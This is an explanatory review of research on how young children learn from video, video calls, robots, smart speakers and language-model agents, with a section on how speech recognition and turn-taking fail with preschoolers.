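*Learning from video* (Strouse and Samson, 2021), the best meta-analysis of the video deficit, includes the Mandarin study among its 59 reports. It combines 122 comparisons between video and face-to-face teaching for children from birth to age 6. The data cover 3,004 participants, according to langcog's *Video deficit*, an online version of the dataset. On average, children learned about half a standard deviation less from video. According to Education Week (2020), this means that if children taught by video scored at the 50th percentile, children taught in person would score at the 69th.

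The gap depends heavily on age and on the task, as the Strouse and Samson figures show.

| Studies | Average deficit, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All | 0.53 |
| Children under 3 | 0.63 |
| Children aged 3 and over | 0.25 |
| Finding a hidden object | 1.00 |
| Imitating actions | 0.58 |
| Learning language | 0.27 |

The video deficit is about a quarter as large for language as for finding hidden objects. In the hidden-object task, a child typically watches on a screen as an adult hides a toy, then has to find it in the real room. Much of the video deficit's reputation comes from tasks like this, which most educational products don't include. The average deficits may also be overestimated. Strouse and Samson found signs of publication bias, so studies that showed a clear deficit may have been more likely to be published.

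Young children may learn less from a video than from a live person but still more than they would from no lesson at all. In *Do semantic contextual cues facilitate transfer learning from video in toddlers?*, toddlers aged 2 and 2.5 years averaged 0.52 on a measure of imitation after a live demonstration, 0.34 after a video and 0.01 after no demonstration. A 2023 meta-analysis by Jing and colleagues, summarised by EdCentral, covered children with an average age of about 3 years 4 months. In experiments, screen media had a small positive effect on vocabulary, and the effect was larger for e-books than for television and video.

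### Why a screen teaches less

The most obvious difference between a recording and a person is that a recording can't reply. In 2006, Troseth, Saylor and Archer tested whether this matters by having an adult tell 24-month-olds where to find a toy. Lovato and Waxman (2016), in *Young Children Learning from Touch Screens*, report that the children found the toy 77% of the time when the adult was in the room and 27% when she was on a screen.

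In the second experiment, the adult first spent five minutes with each child over a live video link. She used the child's name, played "Simon Says", chatted with the parent about things like the child's recent birthday, and told the child to look for a sticker under the chair. These children then found the toy 65% of the time, compared with 35% for children who had instead watched a recording of her five minutes with someone else. The sticker may have been as important as the conversation, because finding it showed the child that what the woman on the screen said was true of the room the child was sitting in.

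Software can also respond to a child simply by reacting to touch. In a tablet experiment that Lovato and Waxman describe, a woman on the screen took objects out of boxes and named one of them. Toddlers of 24 to 30 months learned the word when they had to touch the particular box to see what was inside, but not when a touch anywhere on the screen restarted the video or when they just watched. Children of 30 to 36 months learned it in all three versions. Nobody was replying to the younger toddlers, so touching the box probably helped by directing their attention to it at the right moment.

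A second possible cause is that objects on a screen are flat, usually the wrong size, and impossible to pick up, so a child has to work out that the picture stands for the real thing. Toddlers under 30 months have similar trouble when a live adult uses a scale model of a room to show where a toy is hidden, which suggests that a friendly, responsive adult doesn't remove the problem. Puzzle experiments also support this explanation. *Let's Chat* (Troseth, Strouse and colleagues, 2018) cites several in which infants and toddlers had trouble when they moved from a screen to a real puzzle or from a real puzzle to a screen. A presenter's failure to reply can't easily explain the trouble in moving from a real puzzle to a screen.

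The third explanation is that toddlers have learned to ignore people on screens. A television presenter never comments on the child's own toys, so a child who has watched television may reasonably conclude that nothing the presenter says applies at home. Troseth and colleagues point to studies in which infants who had first seen a person on a recording reacted less to a person who tried to engage them over live video. They also describe preschoolers who learned the name of a new toy after hearing that it was "bought downtown" for local children, but not after hearing that it came from a faraway country. In another study, more toddlers learned a word from television when a parent pointed out that the objects on the screen were the same as the ones in the room. That remark would have made the lesson seem relevant, but it would also have helped a child match the flat picture to the solid object.

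These causes can operate together, and Strouse and Samson think that several do. Their analysis did not find a smaller deficit for live video than for recordings. This is not strong evidence that replying to the child is unimportant, because in most of the live-video studies the video was one-way, so the adult on the screen could not see the child. Only a few studies, all of them on language, used two-way video.

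### Verbs over a video call

The most influential study of two-way video is Roseberry, Hirsh-Pasek and Golinkoff's 2014 experiment. They taught four invented verbs to 36 toddlers aged 24 to 30 months. "Meeping", for example, meant turning a toy in an unusual way. A third learned from a woman in the room, a third from the same woman over a video call, and a third, the yoked control group, from a recording of her call with a different child.

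For the test, the toddlers watched two clips from *Sesame Beginnings* side by side while a voice asked, "Where is meeping?" Those taught in person or by video call looked longer at the matching action, with no significant difference between the two groups. Those who had watched the yoked recording showed no sign of learning the verbs. Troseth and colleagues add that toddlers who looked more at the caller's eyes during the warm-up later learned more verbs.

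The society that published the study presented it as evidence for responsive conversation with caring adults (SRCD, 2013). In the release, Hirsh-Pasek warned that young children don't learn language well when adults merely park them in front of a screen. The experiment does support the value of a reply, but it had only 12 toddlers in each group. Also, the woman in a yoked recording praises answers the viewer never gave and waits for somebody else to respond, which may put a toddler off more than an ordinary children's programme would. Part of the advantage of the calls could therefore come from how off-putting the recording was.

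### The "modi" experiment

Troseth and colleagues ran a larger experiment, with 176 toddlers in two age groups that averaged about 24 and 30 months. The speaker was either in the room or on a screen, and either responsive or unresponsive, which made four conditions with 22 toddlers from each age group in each. The responsive speaker used the child's name, made eye contact and paused if the child got distracted. The unresponsive one kept smiling and talking on schedule, even when she was sitting across the table.

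To make the lesson difficult, the speaker put one unfamiliar object into an opaque bucket and another into a clear bin. Then she looked into the bucket and said, "Here's a modi! I see a modi!" To learn the word correctly, toddlers had to follow her gaze to the object they couldn't see instead of connecting the word with the one in view. Afterwards, a different researcher, who didn't know which object was the modi, held out both real objects and asked for the modi four times. Each correct choice earned a point, so guessing would give an average of 2 out of 4.

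| Speaker | 24 months: average (standard deviation) | 30 months: average (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| In the room, responsive | 2.64 (1.40) | 3.09 (1.41) |
| In the room, unresponsive | 1.95 (1.40) | 2.95 (1.50) |
| On video, responsive | 2.23 (1.45) | 2.55 (1.57) |
| On video, unresponsive | 2.18 (1.50) | 2.00 (1.75) |

Both age groups scored reliably above chance with the responsive speaker in the room, and the 30-month-olds also did with the unresponsive speaker in the room. The other five of these eight scores, including all the video scores, are not reliably above chance. The researchers concluded that a responsive speaker on a screen was not enough for toddlers to learn the word.

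### Above chance in one group but not in another

The results don't establish that toddlers learned less from the video call than from the person in the room, because a group that scores significantly above chance and a group that doesn't may hardly differ. Similarly, if the pass mark in an exam is 50, a student with 51 passes and a student with 49 fails, even though their scores are almost the same.

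The standard error measures the uncertainty in a group's average, and equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of children. For the 24-month-olds with the responsive speaker in the room, it is 1.40 divided by the square root of 22, or about 0.30. Their average of 2.64 is 0.64 above chance, or 2.1 standard errors, which is just over the usual threshold of about 2 for statistical significance. For those with the responsive speaker on video, the standard error is about 0.31 and the average is only 0.23 above chance, which is less than one standard error and so below the threshold.

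To test whether the call taught less, we compare the two groups' averages, which differ by 2.64 − 2.23 = 0.41 points. Because both averages are uncertain, the standard error of the difference is larger than that of either average, at √(0.30² + 0.31²), or about 0.43. A difference of about one standard error could easily be chance. The same is true at 30 months, where the difference is 0.54 points and its standard error is 0.45.

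The results also don't rule out that toddlers learned from the calls. For 30-month-olds on the responsive video, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.9 to 3.2, which includes both the score expected from guessing and the 3.09 that toddlers of the same age scored with the responsive speaker in the room.

In a direct comparison, 30-month-olds learned more from a speaker in the room than from one on a screen, with averages of about 3.0 and 2.3 when responsive and unresponsive speakers are combined. This is good evidence of a video deficit at that age. At 24 months, there were no significant differences between the conditions, and the combined averages were 2.3 and 2.2. Responsiveness made no significant difference to learning at either age.

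The wide spread of scores is another reason for caution. If every child guessed afresh on each of the four trials, the standard deviation would be 1. In the experiment it ranged from 1.40 to 1.75, which suggests that many children settled on one object and kept choosing it. They did tend to prefer the ceramic hook to the mop holder. If a child always picks the hook, four trials provide little more information than one.

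Inattention doesn't explain the results either. According to the paper's table of averages, the 24-month-olds watched about 96% of the video lessons and 85% of the live ones, although its text describes them as watching the live lessons more. How long a toddler watched did not predict whether she learned the word.

### Where the two experiments really disagree

The gap between the live lesson and the responsive video call is almost the same in these two experiments, although researchers often treat one as showing that video calls work and the other as showing that they don't. Strouse and Samson calculate the gap as 0.31 standard deviations in the verb experiment, and as 0.28 at 24 months and 0.36 at 30 months in the modi experiment. In their two other comparisons with a two-way link, children did worse with the call by 0.34 at about 17 months and slightly better with it, by 0.18, at about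 33 months. None of these estimates is precise enough to distinguish from zero. Detecting a gap of 0.3 reliably would take roughly 175 children in each group, and these experiments had 12 and 22.

The studies' results differ mainly on whether a responsive caller teaches more than an unresponsive person on a screen. In the verb experiment, she clearly did. In the modi experiment, the difference was 0.05 points at 24 months and 0.55 at 30 months, neither of them significant. A third study, by Myers and colleagues in 2017, supports the verb experiment's result. Children aged 12 to 25 months had six sessions with a researcher, either over video calls or on recordings, and those aged 22 to 24 months learned words better from the calls.

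Differences in the lessons could account for much of this.

| | Verb experiment (2014) | Six-session study (2017) | Modi experiment (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with the caller before the lesson | Games and use of the child's name | Repeated calls over two weeks | No games on screen |
| Times the child heard each new word | 12 | 18 | 4 |
| What the word referred to | An action in full view | An object like one in the child's hand | An object hidden in a bucket |
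| Test | On a screen | No transfer from screen to real object needed | Real objects |

The warm-up may be the most important difference. In the 2006 study, five minutes of games over a video link were enough to get 24-month-olds to act on what a woman on a screen told them. In the modi experiment, the speaker left the room saying "You're going to see me on TV!", which gave toddlers reason to expect someone who, like other people on TV, would not be talking to them. That experiment also took place before video calls were common at home, and 92% of its toddlers regularly watched recorded programmes. Toddlers who make regular video calls today may expect something different, although the studies that looked for an effect of earlier video-call experience did not find one.

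How the toddlers were tested also matters. In the verb experiment, they learned and were tested on a screen. They had to recognise the action when a different character performed it, but they never had to apply a word from a screen to anything in the room. The modi experiment required this of the video groups but not the live groups, so the live groups had an easier task. Troseth and colleagues think eye contact is an unlikely explanation, since toddlers in the verb experiment learned even though the caller's gaze seemed slightly off, as it does on most video calls.

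Three experiments can't show which of these differences mattered most. To find out, researchers would have to keep the lesson the same, change one feature at a time, and test far more toddlers than any of these studies did.

### An adult beside the child

A parent who watches with the child can also change the result. Troseth and colleagues describe two experiments in which toddlers were more likely to learn words over a video call if an adult next to them had shown them how to respond to the caller. In another study, children aged 6 to 24 months talked to a grandparent on a screen with their mother beside them. The more the mother pointed out things at either end of the call, the more the child did too. Joint attention across a screen is therefore possible before age two, but the mothers may have been following their children's lead as much as teaching them.

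The same seems to hold for recordings. *Reducing harm and promoting positive media use strategies*, a review of research on media and young children, found no scientific support for educational claims about baby videos such as *Baby Einstein*. It says researchers expect the videos to help only if children watch repeatedly while parents comment, and it attributes any gains to the parents.

A parent's help doesn't entirely remove the disadvantage of learning from a screen instead of a live person. In *2-Year-Olds Learning From 2D Media With and Without Parental Support*, parents used one of two methods to help their children learn actions from a tablet. The children still imitated fewer actions than a comparison group of 93 children who had seen the demonstrations live, a fairly large difference of 0.74 standard deviations. This was despite seeing each action three times on the tablet, compared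 with twice in the live version.

A claim that a product teaches toddlers is harder to support if a parent sat beside the child during the trial and joined in. Such a trial measures the combined effect of the product and the parent, not what the same child would learn from using the product alone.

### What a caller can teach, and from what age

The Mandarin experiments had no video-call group, so they did not test whether a responsive caller could teach a 9-month-old foreign speech sounds. For children between about 12 and 21 months, the evidence that video calls build a social connection is stronger than the evidence that they teach words. Gaudreau, King and colleagues (2020), in *Preschoolers Benefit Equally From Video Chat, Pseudo-Contingent Video, and Live Book Reading*, summarise the 2017 study's findings across its whole age range. Children on the calls matched the researcher's timing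 more, for example by waving when she waved, and were more likely to prefer her to a stranger afterwards. Only the oldest learned words better than the children who watched recordings.

Good evidence that children can learn from a video call first appears at around age two. Toddlers aged about 22 to 30 months have learned object names and verbs from a caller and followed her directions to a hidden toy. In each case, the caller had first played or talked with the child over the link, and in the word lessons she repeated each word many times. When the caller did neither, and the toddlers had to connect a word with an object they couldn't see, researchers found no reliable learning even at 30 months. The American Academy of Pediatrics exempted video chat from its 2016 advice against screen media for the youngest children. That exemption is reasonable for keeping in touch with relatives, but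 it isn't evidence that a one-year-old will learn words from a call.

By age 4, children may depend less on getting a reply to learn from a screen. Gaudreau and colleagues had an adult read a storybook to 58 four-year-olds in person, over a video call, or in a recording that asked questions and paused for answers. The groups did not differ on six measures of vocabulary and comprehension, and all three did better than children who had never heard the book. The children answered the reader's questions more when she could hear them, so they noticed the difference even though it didn't show up in their scores. The word "equally" in the paper's title is too strong, because with about 20 children per group, the study could have missed a modest advantage for live reading, just as the modi experiment could have missed one for video calls.

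Gaudreau and colleagues cite an experiment in which three-year-olds passed a demanding test of new verbs only if they had learned from a live adult as well as a video. But preschoolers do pay attention to how characters on a screen treat one another. Breitfeld, Snoberger and Saffran (2026), in *Positive Peer Groups Support Preschoolers' Word Learning*, showed 44 children aged 3 to 5 animated videos of a classroom whose pupils behaved positively or negatively, then taught the children new words. The positive classroom supported word learning, although the cartoon pupils could not respond to the children.

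A talking toy could have an advantage over a video caller because it is a solid object in the child's own room. When the toy names itself or its hat, the child doesn't have to match a flat picture to a real object. But a toy with only a microphone could be at a disadvantage, because it couldn't detect the sticker that the woman in the 2006 experiment knew was under the child's chair.

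## What children have learned from robots and voice agents

Unlike a video caller, a robot can turn its head towards a toy in the child's room. For about two decades, researchers have used this to test what children learn from a machine's gaze. They have also had robots teach words and voice assistants read stories. Most of these machines followed a script or had a hidden human operator, so the experiments are better evidence about the effects of a physical body and well-timed replies than about language models.

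### Looking where a robot looks

A speaker's gaze can show a child what a new word refers to, as in the modi experiment. *Do the Eyes Have It?* (Çetinçelik, Rowland and Snijders, 2021) reviewed 77 papers on children up to age two. Children who were better at following gaze and sharing attention mostly went on to have larger vocabularies.

Babies sometimes follow the "gaze" of unfamiliar objects. Beier and Carey (2013) describe experiments in which babies turned to look where an object was pointing only if it had a face or responded to what they did.

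Babies can follow a robot's gaze without learning much from it. In *The power of human gaze on infant learning*, Okumura, Kanakogi and colleagues (2013) showed babies around their first birthday videos of a person or a humanoid robot looking at one of two objects. The babies followed the gaze of both. When the objects then appeared on their own, babies looked longer at the ignored object after watching the person, but not after watching the robot. Babies often look longer at whatever is newer to them, so they had probably already taken in the object the person looked at. When they could reach for the objects, they also tended to first touch the one the person had looked at, but showed no such preference after the robot's gaze.

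In a further test, the object lit up without a person looking at it. The light drew the babies' attention to the object but produced neither effect, so the person's gaze did more than make them look. Still, *Revisiting the Object‐Processing Paradigm in the Study of Gaze Cues*, a 2025 review, warns that researchers don't know whether a stronger looking preference means a baby has learned more.

In other experiments, young children also made more use of a person's gaze than a robot's. Çetinçelik and colleagues describe one in which 12-month-olds expected to find an object where a person had looked, but not where a robot had. In *The understanding of congruent and incongruent referential gaze in 17-month-old infants*, 32 toddlers watched a person or a robot act on an object, and the person's gaze did more to direct their attention to it. In a Canadian study of word learning, 18-month-olds used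 a human speaker's gaze to work out which object a new word named, but didn't use a robot's, even when the robot had first responded to them. The difference may last well beyond 18 months. According to Neuroscience News' *Children Read Intent in Human Eyes but Not in Robots*, Italian children aged 3 to 5 could read a person's intentions from gaze alone, but not a robot's.

Okumura and colleagues suggest that infants may be predisposed to treat people as special sources of information. Experience could explain the results just as well. A one-year-old has had thousands of hours to learn that people look at interesting things, and has usually never encountered a robot. If experience is the reason, children who grow up with robots might learn more from them. These experiments can't distinguish the two explanations because the researchers didn't follow babies who lived with a robot.

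### When the robot talks, or an adult talks to it

Speech helps babies learn from a robot's gaze. In a second set of videos for babies of about 12 months, Okumura's team had the robot speak. When it greeted the baby by name and also talked about the toy, the babies' looking suggested that they had taken in information about the toy. Sounds that weren't speech had no such effect. Even with speech, the babies didn't reach for the toy the robot had looked at. Speech also helps babies learn from a person's gaze. The 2025 review describes 9-month-olds who showed no sign of learning when the person was silent but did when the person used child-directed speech. These babies also reached for the toy. A talking toy might therefore teach more than a silent robot, but a plush rabbit with fixed eyes can't direct its gaze at an object.

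Toddlers also notice how a robot interacts with other people. In *"Social" robots are psychological agents for infants* (2010), Meltzoff, Brooks and colleagues showed 64 toddlers aged 18 months a metallic robot, 50 cm tall, for just under two minutes. In one group, an adult chatted and played with the robot. When she asked, "Where is your tummy?", it touched its torso, and the two copied each other's arm movements. The other three groups saw disrupted versions of this exchange. Then the adult left, and the robot turned its head four times, each time towards one of two toys.

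| What the toddlers saw first | Toddlers who followed the robot's gaze at least once, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Robot and adult responding to each other | 13 |
| Robot moving, adult sitting still | 7 |
| Robot and adult both moving, but out of step | 9 |
| Adult talking and moving, robot still | 3 |

The robot made the same movements in the first three groups, so its appearance and movements alone can't explain any difference between them. But with only 16 toddlers in each group, the differences between 13 and 9 and between 13 and 7 could be due to chance. The difference between 13 and 3 is much harder to attribute to chance, although part of it may be because the last group watched the robot fail to respond to anything the adult said and may have concluded that it couldn't see or hear.

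The test was also easy to pass, since a toddler only had to follow the robot's gaze once in four turns. On a stricter score, which added a point for each turn if the toddler's first look was correct and subtracted one if it was wrong, the first group averaged only 0.56 out of a possible 4. The experiment didn't test whether the toddlers learned anything about the toys, but it suggests that a parent who chats to a talking toy may encourage a toddler to treat it as something that can see.

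Eye contact can also affect whether toddlers copy a robot. In an experiment described by Ritsumeikan University, toddlers imitated a robot's action when the robot had made eye contact with a human partner. The psychologist Shoji Itakura, one of Okumura's co-authors, concludes that a robot may not need to look human if it gives the right social signals.

### Two weeks with RUBI

The main evidence that toddlers can learn words from a robot comes from RUBI, a robot that researchers at the University of California, San Diego put in a childcare centre. *Sociable robot improves toddler vocabulary skills* (Movellan, Eckhardt and colleagues, 2009) describes a two-week trial in which RUBI ran without an operator and taught words to children aged 18 to 24 months. Their knowledge of those words improved by 27% compared with a matched set that RUBI didn't teach.

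Toddlers of this age learn new words all the time, so without the second set of words, RUBI might have been credited with teaching words they would have picked up anyway. But the comparison can't show that the robot was a better teacher than a person, a song or a tablet that repeated the same words. RUBI also had a touchscreen on its front for games, so the effects of its body and its games are hard to separate.

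An earlier study at the centre lasted much longer but measured play instead of vocabulary. Nursery World's *Toddlers bond with robots* reports that 12 children aged 18 to 24 months spent 45 sessions over five months with RUBI and a smaller robot called QRIO. The quality of the children's play with QRIO improved over the first 27 sessions. It fell over the next 15, when the researchers made the robot behave predictably, and recovered in the last three, when they restored its full range of behaviour. So toddlers don't always lose interest in a robot after a few days, but they may if it keeps doing the same thing.

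No later trial with children under three seems to have compared weeks of lessons from a robot with the same lessons from a person or a tablet.

### Does a robot teach better than a tablet?

*Second Language Tutoring Using Social Robots* (Vogt, van den Berghe and colleagues, 2019) reports a large trial that compared a robot with a tablet for teaching English words to 194 Dutch-speaking children. The children were older, averaging 5 years 8 months. The researchers published their hypotheses and methods before collecting data, which made it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

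The children had seven one-to-one lessons, averaging about 16 to 19 minutes each, on 34 words such as "more", "behind" and "jumping". They played a game on a tablet while NAO, a small humanoid robot, crouched beside it and talked them through the game. For example, the robot might ask a child to put a monkey in a cage and then touch it. The child would hear "one monkey" in a recorded English voice, and the robot would ask her to repeat the word.

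A draft of *Second Language Tutoring using Social Robots* covers 192 children in four groups. For one group, a robot acted out each English word with its arms. For another, it only pointed. A third group had the same lessons from a tablet, with the robot hidden in a bag and its voice coming from speakers. The control group danced with the robot and had no lessons. The draft gives these average scores:

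| Group | English words translated before lessons, out of 34 | After lessons | Picture test after lessons, out of 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that acted out words | 3.4 | 7.5 | 29.3 |
| Robot that only pointed | 3.6 | 7.8 | 29.5 |
| Tablet alone | 3.9 | 7.7 | 29.4 |
| Dancing, no lessons | 2.8 | 3.8 | 25.0 |

Children who had lessons could translate about four more words than before, and the control group could translate one more, so the lessons added roughly three words. In the picture test, children had to pick the correct picture from three, so guessing would give an average score of 18. The gains were still there two to five weeks later.

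The robot made no visible difference. In the picture test, children with the robot that only pointed scored 0.1 points higher than those with the tablet alone (95% confidence interval about −2.3 to 2.5), while the lessons added about 4.4 points. The trial therefore rules out a large benefit from the robot's presence in lessons like these, but not a small one. The researchers noticed that children mostly concentrated on the tablet, and the robot may have distracted them from it.

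The trial is a poor test of conversation, though it is a good test of the effect of a robot's body. Speech recognition was too unreliable to use with children this young, so a researcher sat behind the child and pressed a button whenever the child tried to repeat a word. The robot then praised the attempt whether or not it was right. In a pilot with automatic voice detection, the robot had sometimes praised children who hadn't repeated the word, and sometimes kept waiting after a child had whispered it. The tablet, in contrast, could detect whether a child had moved the right monkey.

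The study also had no group with a human teacher. Vogt and colleagues think a teacher who stuck to the same script might have got similar results, but that a skilled teacher would have adapted the lesson to each child.

A smaller Dutch field experiment did find an advantage for a robot. In three rounds of storytelling exercises, 63 children aged 4 to 6 used either a tablet or a robot with no tablet beside it, and those with the robot gained more over time. But a hidden person helped control the robot, so the advantage may have come partly from human understanding of what the children said. Better replies don't guarantee more learning, either. When researchers varied the feedback a robot gave preschoolers in second-language lessons, the children learned about the same number of words on average in every version.

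### Robots as storytellers

Jacqueline Kory-Westlund and colleagues (2017) had a robot read a picture book to 45 children, who were about 5 years old on average, and ask them questions along the way in either an expressive or a flat voice. Children who heard the expressive voice concentrated more, and their retellings were closer to the robot's version. Four to six weeks later, 34 of the children told the story again, and those from the expressive group told longer versions. Among children who had answered the robot's questions, those in the expressive group were also more likely to recognise the new words.

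That experiment shows that a robot's voice matters, but it had no human reader for comparison. In another storytelling experiment, the robot matched its stories to the language level of some of the children. Children who copied more of the robot's phrases scored higher on a vocabulary test afterwards. Imitating the robot may have helped them learn, or children who were good with words may have found it easier to imitate.

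In direct comparisons, preschoolers have sometimes learned less from a robot than from a person. In a Japanese experiment, 4- and 5-year-olds watched a video of either a woman or a robot naming unfamiliar objects. They chose the right objects more often after watching the woman. The 5-year-olds did better than chance with the robot, but the 4-year-olds didn't. Because the lesson was on video and the robot couldn't respond to the children, the experiment is weak evidence about how well children learn from a robot in the room.

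Sivridag and Mani (2024), in *Children's word learning from socially contingent robots*, used robots that responded to the children. Children learned new words equally well whether they or the robot led the activity. They followed the robot's gaze, but how often they did so made no difference to how well they learned. The children probably had other ways to work out what the words meant, so a toy that can't direct its gaze may still teach words to children who have those other ways.

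There is much less evidence on whether robots can teach social behaviour. NTT's *Interaction with Robots Found to Promote Prosocial Behavior in Five-Year-Olds* (2025) describes an experiment in which 5-year-olds behaved more helpfully or generously in front of a robot after it had spoken and gestured to them. The source is a press release, and NTT hopes to develop companion robots for early education. The finding also doesn't imply that children would be kinder to one another when the robot isn't there.

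### A smart speaker that asks about the story

In dialogic reading, an adult stops during a story to ask a child about it and responds to the answer. It is an effective way to build preschoolers' vocabulary. Ying Xu and her colleagues have tested whether a voice agent can do the same.

Their agent read a story through a smart speaker and asked questions the researchers had written in advance. It sorted each answer into one of several expected types and gave the reply prepared for that type. If it asked why a bear looked sad, for example, it might have one reply for "he lost his hat", another for a wrong answer and another for silence. Unlike the Dutch robot's praise, these replies were contingent on the child's response.

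In an experiment published in 2021, 90 children aged 3 to 6 heard a story from either a voice agent or an adult, both of which asked questions and responded. The two groups understood the story about equally well, but children with the adult said more, used a wider range of words and stayed closer to the topic. Those with the agent spoke more clearly, perhaps because they were trying to help a machine understand them. So a test of story comprehension can miss how much a child gets to practise talking, which matters for language.

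A second experiment, with 117 children aged 3 to 6, added stories without dialogue. The researchers randomly assigned each child to hear the agent or a person read, with or without questions. Dialogue improved comprehension with both partners. It also led children to say more about the story and less about other things. Because some children heard the agent read without asking questions, we can tell that the dialogue itself helped, not just the novelty of a talking speaker.

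But the result doesn't establish that the agent was as good as the person. If the four groups were of equal size, each had about 29 children, and the experiment could reliably detect a difference between two groups only if it was at least around three-quarters of a standard deviation. That is larger than the average video deficit.

Xu's team also added a conversational agent to *Elinor Wonders Why*, a science cartoon for preschoolers, so that Elinor could ask viewers questions and reply to their answers. Children who watched this version did better on a science test straight afterwards than those who watched the ordinary broadcast. The comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from Elinor's replies, because being asked a question may help by itself. In the video-reading experiment with four-year-olds, a recording that merely paused for answers worked about as well as a live reader.

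### What language models add

A scripted agent can only handle answers that its makers anticipated. Suppose the agent asks why a bear is sad, and a four-year-old answers, "because my grandpa went to hospital too". A scripted agent may treat this as a wrong answer and repeat the question, whereas a language model can reply to the remark about grandpa and then return to the bear. But nobody can check all of the model's replies in advance.

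Very few studies have measured what young children learn from an agent of this kind. One of the closest tested Mathemyths, an agent that uses a language model to take turns making up a story with a child and works mathematical terms into the plot. In a 2024 experiment, 35 children aged 4 to 8 made up stories with either the agent or a human partner, and learned about the same amount of mathematical language from each. With so few children, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Many of the children were also six or older, and it is much easier for a language model to hold a conversation with an eight-year-old than with a four-year-old.

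No published trial appears to have tested whether children under three learn words from a language model. For ages 3 to 5, there seems to be no large randomised trial of an AI toy. Researchers at the University of Cambridge have observed young children playing with an AI toy, but observing play doesn't measure learning.

### From a lesson to an open-ended toy

Most of the machines that successfully taught children delivered planned lessons, so these experiments are weaker evidence that an AI toy is educational if it chats about whatever a child brings up. The Dutch children heard each English word at least 10 times when it was introduced, and about two hours of lessons taught them to translate roughly three extra words. A chatting toy might say "enormous" once and not again for a month. Its maker could instruct it to repeat a few chosen words in different games over several weeks, which would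 bring it closer to what researchers have tested.

Adults also helped the children in these robot studies. In the Dutch trial, a researcher brought each child to a separate room, encouraged her to answer and stayed until the end. Someone had also decided beforehand which answers were right. A child alone in her bedroom with a toy has none of that help, so she may well learn less.

Studies of older machines may underestimate what newer ones could do. Vogt's team relied on a tablet because the robot couldn't understand children's speech or reliably track objects. A toy that could understand what a child said might give better examples and detect when she was confused. That possibility is a good reason to run a trial, but it isn't evidence that such a toy would work better.

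Most of the tests took place soon after the lesson and covered only what the machine had just taught. The Dutch trial and the storytelling robot study followed up a few weeks later, but neither measured whether children's overall vocabulary grew or whether they talked more in everyday life. Vogt and colleagues also describe an earlier two-week trial in which most of the schoolchildren lost interest in a robot, possibly because they had trouble understanding it.

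Applying results from preschoolers to toddlers is especially risky. Dialogic reading relies on asking children questions about a story, and a 15-month-old cannot follow the plot or say why a character is sad.

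## Where speech systems fail with very young speakers

The Dutch robot tutor needed a researcher behind the child to register when the child spoke, but an AI toy has to work without one. Suppose a three-year-old playing with a talking plush rabbit points at a toy bus and says, "He wants... he wants... that one." To answer sensibly, the rabbit's software has to detect that he has finished, transcribe his words correctly, identify what "that one" refers to, and generate a reply that suits a three-year-old.

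### When has he finished?

In adult conversation, the next speaker starts after about a quarter of a second. Preschoolers take 0.8 to 1.8 seconds on average, according to *Evolutionary Background of Precise Vocal–Respiratory Temporal Coordination in Human Infants*. Children may be faster with a familiar adult. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* also collects measurements of spoken conversation, in which the typical gap between child and caregiver shrank from about 0.87 seconds at 20 months to 0.52 seconds at around 3 years 4 months. Young children talking to each other left gaps of 0.9 to 1.5 seconds. *Human turn-taking development* reports that infants' replies slow down at around 9 months and speed up again by about 18 months. No single wait time will therefore suit every age.

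A pause in the middle of the boy's sentence is harder to handle than the pause before it. *Turn‐Taking and Vocal Coordination in Mother–Child Mixed‐Hearing Dyads*, a study of Italian children with cochlear implants, also measured children with normal hearing, whose pauses between stretches of their own speech averaged 1.04 to 1.15 seconds. Some of these pauses probably fell between two separate remarks, but a toy that waits one second before replying will still interrupt many unfinished sentences. If the rabbit starts talking after "he wants", the language model gets only half the sentence, and the rabbit's voice may drown out the rest.

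Waiting longer before replying reduces interruptions but delays every reply, even when the child has finished. *ELLA* (Antony, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports both problems with a storytelling robot for children aged 4 to 6 that uses a language model. The first prototype took about 10 seconds to answer, and children talked over it or lost interest while they waited. The final version treated a child as finished after 1.5 seconds of silence, or after half a second if the software judged the sentence complete. In family homes, it still sometimes interrupted children and sometimes answered too late to keep the conversation going.

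| Timing | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Adult replying to an adult | 0.25 |
| Preschooler replying | 0.8–1.8 |
| Silence between stretches of a hearing child's own speech | 1.04–1.15 |
| Silence after which ELLA replied, unless the sentence seemed complete | 1.5 |
| ELLA's first prototype replying | about 10 |

Software can do better by predicting the end of a turn from the speaker's words and voice, as people do. *Applying General Turn-taking Models to Conversational Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) reports that this approach cut a robot's median response time from 2.7 to 1.5 seconds in tests with adults and reduced interruptions. In *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?*, Bayrak, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) simulated a similar method on recordings of Turkish video calls and got shorter delays at the same interruption rate.

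It is unclear how well this carries over to preschoolers. A model of adult grammar would classify "He wants" as unfinished, but "want bus" may be all a two-year-old intends to say. The prediction also depends on the system recognizing the words correctly, which it may fail to do.

### How many words does it get wrong?

The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate. Someone writes down what the speaker said, counts the words the software replaced, left out or added, and divides by the number of words spoken. If a child says "he wants that one" and the software produces "he once that", it has replaced one of the four words and dropped another, so the error rate is 50%.

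Word error rate can exceed 100% because added words count as errors. *Meet the winners of the On Top of Pasketti*, by Flasterstein, Daley and Moshontz, gives an example from a 2026 competition in recognising children's speech. A child said "firetruck" and the software produced "why do not you wear". With one word replaced and four added for a single spoken word, the error rate was 500%.

Flasterstein and colleagues report that leading speech recognisers get 40% to 80% of children's words wrong, compared with under 10% for the best systems on adult speech. Averages like these don't show how much accuracy depends on a child's age. Li (2026), in *Age-Aware Adapter Tuning for Children's Speech Recognition*, tested a widely used recogniser before and after extra training on the competition's recordings of children. DrivenData's *On Top of Pasketti* gives figures for an open model that the organisers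 built from the winning entries.

| Age | Li: before training on child speech | Li: after training | Competition's open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 58% | about 37% | 31% |
| 5–7 | 34% | about 15% | 11% |
| 8–11 | 15% | about 8% | 10% |

Training on children's voices helps a great deal, but at ages 3 and 4 even the best of these systems gets almost one word in three wrong. The youngest group in Li's test had only 13 children, so its figures are rough. The comparison between ages also isn't entirely fair, because the older children mostly read long sentences aloud, while the youngest said single words and short phrases, which give the software less context to guess from.

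Some results for preschoolers look much better. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) reviews two sets of American preschool recordings. In one, software got 15.0% of the children's words wrong and 14.7% of the adults'. In the other, the figures were 18% for children aged 3 to 5 and 12% for adults. An older system scored only 57.8% on preschoolers in classrooms.

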